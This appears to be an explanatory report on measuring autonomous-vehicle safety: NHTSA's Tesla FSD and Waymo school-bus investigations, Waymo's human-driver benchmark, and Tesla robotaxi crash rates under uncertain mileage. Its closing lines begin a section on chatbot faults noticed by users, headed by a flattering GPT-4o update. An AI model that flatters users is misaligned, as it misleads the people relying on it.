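Owners supplied three-quarters of the incidents but only about a fifth of the crashes and injuries, because the General Order requires Tesla to report an incident only if there was a crash. If a Tesla on FSD runs a red light and hits nothing, Tesla doesn't have to report it, even if the car recorded the whole event. A police officer who sees it may ticket the driver, but has no duty to tell NHTSA and may never learn that FSD was on. NHTSA therefore learns of it only if somebody chooses to complain or publish an account. The three media reports, which NHTSA lists separately, were reviews and test drives in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes.

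The complaints and the General Order reports described the same faults. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or that misread the signal. It also had six General Order reports of cars that entered an intersection on red and crashed, and four of those crashes involved injuries. Another 18 complaints, two General Order reports and two media reports concerned cars that entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

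Some owners added that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. The lack of warning matters because NHTSA wants to know whether a driver supervising a Level 2 system has time to react.

Combining the two kinds of report makes violations look more likely to end in a crash than they are. Crashes make up 14 of the 58 incidents, or about one in four. But if Tesla reported 80% of the relevant crashes, and owners complained about only 1% of the violations that caused no crash, the 11 crashes outside the complaints would represent about 14, and the 41 complaints without a crash would represent 4,100 violations. About one violation in 300 would then end in a crash. These reporting rates are invented, but crashes are surely more likely to be reported than violations that cause no crash.

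If NHTSA counted each crash once, the three crashes in the complaints column did not come from General Order reports. They may have fallen below the order's reporting threshold, or Tesla may not have known about them.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### Crashes that no owner complained about

The investigation of FSD in poor visibility, PE24031, relied on mandated crash reports rather than owner complaints. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four General Order reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD on after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The agency's list of related owner complaints, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024), was empty. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes,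 and NHTSA's new list of complaints was also empty.

Owners may not have known that there was a fault to report. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD. In the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted drivers about its cameras only immediately before impact, or not at all. A driver dazzled by the same sun that impaired the cameras could easily blame the glare rather than FSD. Tesla had also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable in 2024, changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime.

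Drivers have even less to notice when there is no crash. A driver can see that the car has run a red light, but if the cameras lose track of a vehicle far ahead for two seconds and then find it again, the drive feels normal. Some owners may also not report a serious crash because they were legally responsible for supervising the car and don't want to describe their own conduct in writing.

The General Order revealed the problem, but slowly and incompletely. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects impaired visibility. Its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it probably would not have changed the other six.

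NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla during the investigation. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. So even if there had been no complaints or General Order reports, that would have been weak evidence that FSD could handle glare.

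On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The new opening file, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists six more crashes to examine, all from General Order reports. Tesla had until August 12 to answer the July letter.

### Driverless cars and school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting students off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites one media report of the incident, but the agency judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was driving about two million more each week.

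There were many other incidents, but mileage was a poor indicator of when they happened. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release that it deployed widely only in mid-September. The new software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. If that explanation is right, most of the 100 million miles provide no evidence about this fault, because the cars drove them on older software.

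The best count came from the school district in Austin, Texas. Its buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the stop arms are out, so the district can record a violation without a complaint. Tanya Topka of NHTSA told Waymo in a November 24 email that the district had documented 19 incidents (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The total had reached 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one case the car passed while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations.

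Waymo found the first known event caused by the fault through its own fleet monitoring. By October its engineers were analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, so the company was tracking the kind of rate that outsiders lacked. The General Order did not require Waymo to report any of these incidents because none involved a collision.

Waymo finished updating the software on November 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

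The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes a later case with a different immediate cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No," and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. The NTSB published this preliminary account in March, while its investigation was still under way.

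On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The agency has not published the total, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

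The later incidents show that the recall did not end the behavior. Although most incidents came after the fix, it may still have reduced their rate, which can't be calculated without the total and the dates. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 45 in the nine school months after it, most would have come afterward, but the monthly rate would have halved.

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and citations miss some incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. The company said the first known event led to no citation.

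### Obstructing emergency crews

The evidence on emergency crews is much harder to assess. In a July 8, 2026, letter to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) said it had found "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with first responders. It said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter names no company or city and doesn't give the number of incidents.

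The General Order does not require police officers, firefighters or paramedics, the most likely witnesses, to report anything. It requires a company to report a blocked ambulance only if there is also a crash. One fire department may keep careful records that never reach federal regulators, and another may keep none. The public therefore can't tell whether obstruction is becoming more common, or whether one operator is responsible for most of it.

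NHTSA argued that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency." It told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency did not specify penalties. About a week later, Transport Topics (2026) reported that the meetings were still planned for the coming weeks. The letter was a public demand, so it did not by itself start a defect investigation with a defined set of vehicles and incidents.

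Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to investigate behavior that causes no crash. In October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). NHTSA estimated the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### How an investigation turns signals into rates

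Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand the exposure data that complaints and General Order reports lack. A company that fails to answer fully and on time risks civil penalties. The agency sent detailed demands in all three of the larger cases, including *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to Tesla and *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo.

| | FSD and traffic laws | FSD in poor visibility | Waymo and school buses |
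|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Equipped vehicles, and monthly miles with FSD on and off | Monthly miles in each driving mode since July 2024 | Number of times each vehicle met a stopped school bus |
| Events | Complaints, claims, lawsuits and internal reports | Crashes in poor visibility with FSD on in the last 15 seconds | Alleged violations, citations and how Waymo learned of each |
| Records | Logs and video, with a crash timeline from 30 seconds before the first violation | Logs, video, alerts and speed at impact | Video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, even without a crash |

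The request about traffic laws would let NHTSA calculate reported violations per mile driven on FSD. Tesla must break down the mileage by whether the owner bought FSD, subscribed or had a free trial. Investigators could then test whether newcomers have more trouble, which they could not determine from the volunteers' logs. The agency also wants the FSD mileage of each car in a report.

Even this rate could be far too low. NHTSA asked for incidents that Tesla had received reports of or otherwise knew about. Finding those takes less work than searching every car's data for red-light violations, so the agency also told Tesla to describe how it searched. If Tesla looked only at complaints, dividing them by billions of miles would give the rate of complaints rather than the rate of violations.

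For school buses, the best measure of exposure is the number of encounters with stopped buses. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, encounters 20,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 20 of them. That is only two violations per million miles, because most of the miles involve no stopped bus, but one in every 1,000 encounters. A comparison with human drivers would need a count of their encounters too. Stop-arm cameras don't provide that by themselves, since they record drivers who fail to stop but don't count those who stop correctly.

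Mileage has a similar weakness in the visibility case, because total miles on FSD don't reveal how many were driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has another way to measure that fault. It asked for test results for the software that is supposed to recognize impaired vision, including how many bad conditions it caught and how many it missed:

share missed = missed bad conditions ÷ (caught bad conditions + missed bad conditions)

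Such tests can reveal a weakness before there are enough crashes to measure it, but their value depends on how closely Tesla's test scenes resemble the roads where drivers use FSD. NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla had made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems. A more sensitive detector would probably catch more bad conditions but also raise more false alarms, so reporting only one of these error rates could make a change look like an improvement when it made the system worse overall.

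### When complaints are good evidence

Owner complaints are few and unverified when they arrive, and news coverage can prompt more of them, so they can't be used to estimate how often FSD breaks traffic laws.

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints in the traffic-law case and FSD had driven about 6.4 billion miles, or about 100 million miles per complaint. Volunteers logging v13.2 had recorded a critical disengagement of any kind every 444 miles. The two figures measure different events, but the size of the gap makes it implausible that most serious mistakes lead to a complaint.

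The growth in complaints also does not show that FSD was getting worse. In the eight weeks after the investigation opened, complaints in the file rose from 44 to 62, General Order reports from 11 to 14 and media reports from three to four. News of the investigation may have prompted owners to report old incidents, and NHTSA may have found more relevant complaints already in its records. Cars were also driving more miles on FSD. NHTSA asked Tesla when each incident happened and when it was reported, which would help separate new incidents from old ones reported late.

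The objections matter less when investigators are asking whether a fault exists, because they can check a specific location. Several of the incidents in the file occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable there. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

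Regulators can also verify a complaint after it is filed. An owner might wrongly believe that FSD was on, or might blame it to excuse a traffic ticket. NHTSA asked Tesla for the logs and video related to each complaint, which may show whether the system was on, what color of light it detected and whether the driver pressed the accelerator. If the records are missing, the agency has to rely on witnesses, police reports or similar incidents elsewhere.

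Publicity weakens complaints as evidence most when owners repeat a story they have already seen in the news. It matters less when they give specific details that were not public, or when their accounts match crashes that Tesla had to report. In the traffic-law case, the General Order reports independently showed cars entering intersections on red. The complaints added many cases without a crash, which suggests that the collisions were part of a wider problem with how FSD handles traffic signals.

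## Robotaxi crash rates with and without published mileage

Waymo publishes its mileage, though the General Order doesn't require it, so outsiders can calculate crash rates from its crash reports. Tesla published only occasional mileage totals for most of its robotaxi service's first 16 months. Writers who estimated the missing mileage differently reached very different conclusions about the same few crashes.

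### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo's Safety Impact page calculates crash rates by dividing the crashes in the company's mandatory reports by its "rider-only" miles, those driven with no human driver. Waymo's own count of these miles had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

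Waymo compares its rates with a human benchmark, which it builds in five steps:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison.
2. It matches the outcomes. An airbag crash, for example, is one in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report on its own crash and applies the same police severity codes as the human data.
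3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash one of its cars is in, so 3.3 is the fair comparison.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage.
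5. It weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, using small map squares.

The last step uses this formula:

weighted benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there)

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet had 3.5 injury crashes per million miles, its rate would be 25% higher than the citywide average but 27% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

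The human mileage in Waymo's benchmark is an annual average, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too lenient or too strict depending on how much of its driving Waymo does then. This makes the benchmark coarser than Quartz (2026) suggests when it describes it as human drivers on identical routes in the same period.

### The results through June 2026

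| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
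| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

The first three crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts using the exact Poisson method, with the human rate assumed to be known. They account for random variation in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

The injury result depends heavily on two parts of the benchmark, San Francisco's human crash rate and the correction for unreported crashes. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its human rate is so high. If the benchmark used twice the true rate for San Francisco, the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 74%. Neither error could plausibly eliminate Waymo's advantage.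 The reduction varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

In its September announcement, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injury. It subtracts 183 actual crashes from 1,024 expected ones and assumes one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the same subtraction gives about 510. "At least" is too strong because the correction relies on a national estimate of underreporting that may not fit these five cities.

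Articles from earlier in 2026 quote older releases. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), for instance, gives 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. Later releases put the reduction at 92% over 170 million miles and 94% over 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, each of these figures works out to about three serious crashes in total, so the percentage seems to have risen because the fleet drove more miles without another serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 31 such crashes in the 144 million miles driven since the 127-million-mile release.

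The count of three could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when it can't get a police report in time for publication. If three such crashes later turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car that never runs a red light avoids many intersection crashes but can do less to avoid being hit from behind. The page doesn't assign fault, so it's unclear from the page how many of the 88 were caused by another driver hitting a Waymo from behind.

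### The peer-reviewed studies and the insurance claims

The method comes from papers by Waymo's researchers and their co-authors, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In 2024, Scanlon and colleagues published the benchmarks for human drivers, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, that study found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections.

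The figures for June 2026 are almost the same as the earlier ones even though nearly four-fifths of the miles are new, so the earlier results are unlikely to have been luck. But the same company supplied the mileage and led the analysis each time, and peer reviewers who can judge the method don't normally check the mileage data.

Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, instead used liability insurance claims, in which somebody seeks payment for damage or injury. These claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. With so few miles, the absence of injury claims shows only that their true rate was probably below about 0.8 per million miles.

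A second study covered 25 million miles and added a comparison with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

| Reduction in Waymo's claims | Compared with all human-driven vehicles | Compared with newer vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The second column compares Waymo with newer cars, to address the objection that new cars crash less than old ones regardless of who is driving. Newer cars had fewer claims than the average vehicle, but the difference explains very little of Waymo's advantage. The same objection weakens Tesla's FSD statistics much more.

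Swiss Re led the first study in collaboration with Waymo, and three of the study's six authors also worked on Waymo's crash papers. The insurance claims are a separate measure of harm, but the study is not independent of Waymo.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

The mileage comes from Waymo, but only a very large error in it would matter. If Waymo had overstated its miles by a tenth, the injury reduction would fall from 82% to about 80%. The reduction would disappear only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles, less than a fifth of the published total.

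The average driver is too easy to beat because the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also says no public data cover enough taxi crashes and miles for a comparison with taxi drivers. This is a fair account of the data, but the page still can't show whether Waymo drives better than a careful person. A careful driver would need an injury crash rate 82% below average to match Waymo's.

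Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Hunter College researchers found Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and over three times in the San Francisco Bay Area. This seems to contradict the 95% reduction, probably because the New York data use a narrower definition of serious injury, or else because the researchers counted Waymo crashes that the company did not. The company's count of three serious crashes in the 220 million miles through March 2026 comes to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If that were 1.5 times the New York drivers' rate, their rate would be about 0.9, which is lower than the national rate for deaths alone.

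Chance is another problem for the Hunter comparison. If it includes only three Waymo crashes, the reported figure is 1.5 but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. New York's slow traffic may also make crashes there less severe. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is a good idea, but the comparison needs drivers from the same cities and the same definition of a serious crash.

**Robotaxis have driven too few miles to measure a death rate.** Waymo accepts this and publishes no separate death rate. Instead, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show that the system avoids known human mistakes, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only software would make.

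In January 2026, the transportation writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that it was too soon to call robotaxis safer than human drivers. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) discusses this objection. It still holds for deaths, but the evidence is now strong enough to reject it for injuries and airbag deployments in these five cities. Quartz notes that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped beforehand. Waymo's record therefore shows little about rural highways or snow.

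Waymo's cars often travel without passengers, which removes some possible injuries, but this can't explain much of the difference. The injury figures include people outside the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, even though airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

The total mixes many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyze. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring overall safety, but it can hide a fault in one release. The illegal passes of school buses don't appear in the crash rates because nobody was hit.

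### What outsiders can reproduce

Waymo offers its data as spreadsheets. One lists each crash by its NHTSA report number, with the outcomes it counts toward. Others give the miles in each city, the comparisons with the benchmark, and the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles for each map square.

Researchers can therefore match every crash to the federal record, look for reports there that Waymo left out, repeat the weighting and recalculate the intervals. They can also request the police reports to check how Waymo classified injuries, and replace the benchmark with one they prefer, as the Hunter group did. They can't confirm the mileage or find a crash that Waymo never reported. Waymo itself is unlikely to miss an injury crash, since the cars' sensors record collisions.

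### Tesla's service and its early riders

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. It invited selected customers to ride in Model Y cars with a safety monitor aboard, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025). The service started with about a dozen cars, Bloomberg Government reports. The monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and, according to TechSpot, had a switch to stop the car.

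The first public evidence came from passengers' videos. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes how footage of cars breaking traffic laws attracted NHTSA's attention within days of the launch. Tesla had chosen these passengers, and many were enthusiasts. According to Hetzner, the rider who posted that a monitor had to stop the car at a railroad crossing also called the service "an amazing opportunity" in that post and argued for adding more cars. Such a fan has little reason to invent a failure, so the report is fairly credible.

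The petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones also relies on video. The petitioner supplied three links to footage, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

Tesla began running some cars without monitors in January 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the Cybercab, a model with no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on September 3. By December Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, according to a tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

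### One set of crashes and several mileages

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes, but its mileage was much less certain. The company gave a total of 250,000 miles on an investor call, and Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total* dates that figure to early November. Electrek later put the total through November at about 500,000 miles, based on a chart in Tesla's earnings report. Fortune (2026) gives 700,000 paid miles through November and 800,000 by mid-January.

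Hobbyists also tracked Tesla's fleet. Electrek reports that Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M, reverse-engineered the company's app to count the cars in service. A count can help check claims about fleet size, but it gives only a rough idea of how far the cars drive. Another project, Robotaxi Tracker, publishes mileage but takes it from the companies' own reports, so it isn't an independent check.

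For 14 crashes, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from about 7.7 to 23.5. Dividing these numbers by 800,000 miles gives a rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 9.6 to 29.4. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, though anything from 34,000 to 105,000 is plausible.

| Period | Reported crashes | Miles used | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
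|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to early November 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 16 | 4.4 to 41 |
| Launch through November 2025 | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8.2 to 34 |
| Launch through November 2025 | 9 | 700,000 | 13 | 5.9 to 24 |
| Launch to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29 |

The evidence that the service got worse also depends on which mileage figure is right. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that five of the 14 crashes happened in December and January. If the fleet had driven 500,000 miles by the end of November, those five crashes happened over 300,000 miles, and the rate hardly changed. If it had already driven 700,000, they happened over only 100,000 miles, and the rate roughly quadrupled. With a constant crash rate, at least five of the 14 crashes would fall in the last 100,000 of 800,000 miles only about 2% of the time.

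"Paid miles" may also leave out driving between rides, but the crash count includes crashes with no passenger aboard. If 40% of the driving was unpaid, the total would be 1.33 million miles and the rate would fall to 10.5 crashes per million miles.

### Comparisons that were unfair to Tesla

Journalists wrote dramatic headlines about the 14 crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares that rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis look almost nine times worse. Grzelewski's article and Electrek put the difference at about four times. Electrek had earlier estimated that human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes.

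The 500,000-mile figure is based on the number of crashes when it should be based on the number of crashed vehicles. Waymo's third step avoids this mistake. The average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 304,000 miles. Using this figure reduces the difference from almost nine times to about five.

Differences in severity cause a bigger error, because Tesla's reports include many contacts too minor for a police record. In the 17 narratives Tesla released in May 2026, the average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVWire. In several cases, a car, bus, scooter or pedicab hit a robotaxi that wasn't moving. In one April case described by Asianet Newsable, a pickup truck rolled forward into a Tesla at a stop sign.

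The IIHS study of driverless vehicles excluded 78% of crashes as less severe than those people typically report to the police. As a rough estimate, excluding the same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would leave about three, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with a national rate of 3.3 for human drivers. With only three crashes, the uncertainty interval for Tesla's rate runs from about 0.8 to 11, so the data can't show whether the robotaxis did better or worse than human drivers. The 78% comes from other fleets, and the national rate includes freeway driving, which makes it a strict standard for a city taxi.

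Comparing Tesla with another robotaxi company avoids most of this problem, because both report crashes under the General Order. Electrek puts Waymo at one reported crash of any kind every 98,600 miles, or 10.1 per million miles. Tesla's rate of 17.5 is higher, but its uncertainty interval just includes Waymo's rate. Most of Waymo's reports came under the older rule, which also covered minor bumps by other vehicles, so the comparison makes Tesla look slightly better. It is reasonable to suspect that Tesla's monitored cars crashed more often than Waymo's driverless ones, but 14 crashes are too few to prove it.

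Waymo made the argument about severity long before Tesla had a robotaxi service. Waymo (2023) proposed comparing only events that human drivers would typically report, and counted two such collisions in its first million rider-only miles.

Tesla's reports can also understate severity. EVXL found that the company amended a July 2025 report five months later to add a minor injury and hospitalization. The number of crashes stayed the same, but any injury rate calculated before the amendment would have needed correcting.

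### Monitors and remote drivers

A safety monitor, like a driver supervising FSD, prevents some crashes, and Tesla hasn't published how many. A high crash rate is therefore more worrying with monitors aboard than without them. Monitors could also occasionally cause a crash, for example by stopping the car suddenly in front of another vehicle.

Removing the monitors should have shown how much they had contributed to safety. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, so their rate was about 12 crashes per million miles, with an uncertainty interval of 7.7 to 18. This is somewhat lower than the rate of 17.5 for monitored cars in the first seven months, but the difference could easily be chance.

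The monitors may still have been useful. The software had changed in the meantime, and Tesla decided which cars went without a monitor, where and at what hours. If it started with the easiest streets, the driverless crash rate would look good no matter how many crashes the monitors had been preventing. A better test would assign monitors at random to cars running the same software in the same area.

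Crashes under remote control also complicate the count. Motorhead identifies five in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the robotaxi had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Walford describes one in Houston, where the operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a crash with a remote operator driving.

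These five crashes belong in the service's record because passengers and pedestrians face the risk whoever is driving. They show that the software needed a remote driver's help, but they aren't evidence that it steered badly. In two of the five reports, the remote driver appears only in the narrative.

Loynds (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This was inevitable, because the General Order covers only crashes. Calculating the share of takeovers that end in a collision would require a count of all takeovers, which Tesla hasn't published.

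Four of the eight Cybercab crashes reported in the same article's headline involved test cars with steering wheels and a human supervising. One of the eight happened at 53 mph, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. Neither count can be converted to a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

### Tesla's driverless mileage

In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Federal data include six driverless Tesla crashes in May and June alone, so the claim can be true only if Tesla considers none of the six notable. That may be fair, since most of Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been trivial, but nobody can test the claim without knowing what Tesla counts as notable.

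Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reports that the total reached 1 million miles by early September. This mileage helps in assessing Motorhead's warning of a surge. Driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet drove roughly as far in September as in all previous months combined. The crash rate was about 18 per million miles through August and about six in September. Some September reports may have arrived late, so the actual drop could be smaller, but the figures don't suggest that the rate was rising.

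In October Tesla began publishing weekly driverless mileage in a safety report. The figures here come from an automatically generated Chinese news item, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Through October 18 the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles), which fits the earlier totals. Tesla reported no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance.

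Tesla's claim of no injuries is hard to reconcile with its crash reports. Its September report on the Dallas pothole, reproduced by The Machine Record, lists an alleged minor injury with hospitalization. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that Tesla reported the same way. Tesla may have left these out because it considered the injuries unproven or didn't regard hitting a pothole as a crash. Waymo counts any alleged injury. By that standard, Tesla's total might be one or two, still well below nine.

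Mileage comparisons also need matching dates. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Elon Musk declared victory because Tesla had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Waymo's figure was its weekly average for April through June, while Tesla's was for its latest and best week in October. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, and Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week.

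On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out that the company didn't say whether this included miles with monitors or earlier testing. Driverless miles alone could account for the total only if the fleet had since averaged nearly twice the mileage of its best week in October. Dividing the 43 crashes through September by 10 million miles would give a favorable rate of 4.3 per million, but the mileage would cover two more months than the crash count.

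The airbag figure is the most useful part of Tesla's report because airbag deployments are easy to define and rarely disputed. Tesla reports none in 3.1 million miles, which by the rule of three means the rate is below about 1.0 per million miles with 95% confidence. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out to 1.3, and Waymo's benchmark for Austin is 2.3. Tesla's driverless fleet therefore probably has a lower rate of airbag deployments than human drivers, at least on the streets and at the times Tesla has chosen.

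The same record can't show whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo, whose cars are in 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have a 41% chance of driving 3.1 million miles without an airbag crash. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than Waymo's, Tesla would need about 10.3 million driverless miles in total without an airbag crash, which would take another 13 weeks at its best October pace.

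## What chatbot users noticed and what they missed

Crash statistics count events that are easy to recognize, such as airbag deployments. Most chatbot failures involve no such event, and companies learn about many of them only when users complain. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published detailed accounts of faults that internal tests missed and users noticed. The complaints were justified every time, but in OpenAI's case users had also helped cause the fault.

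### The flattering GPT-4o update

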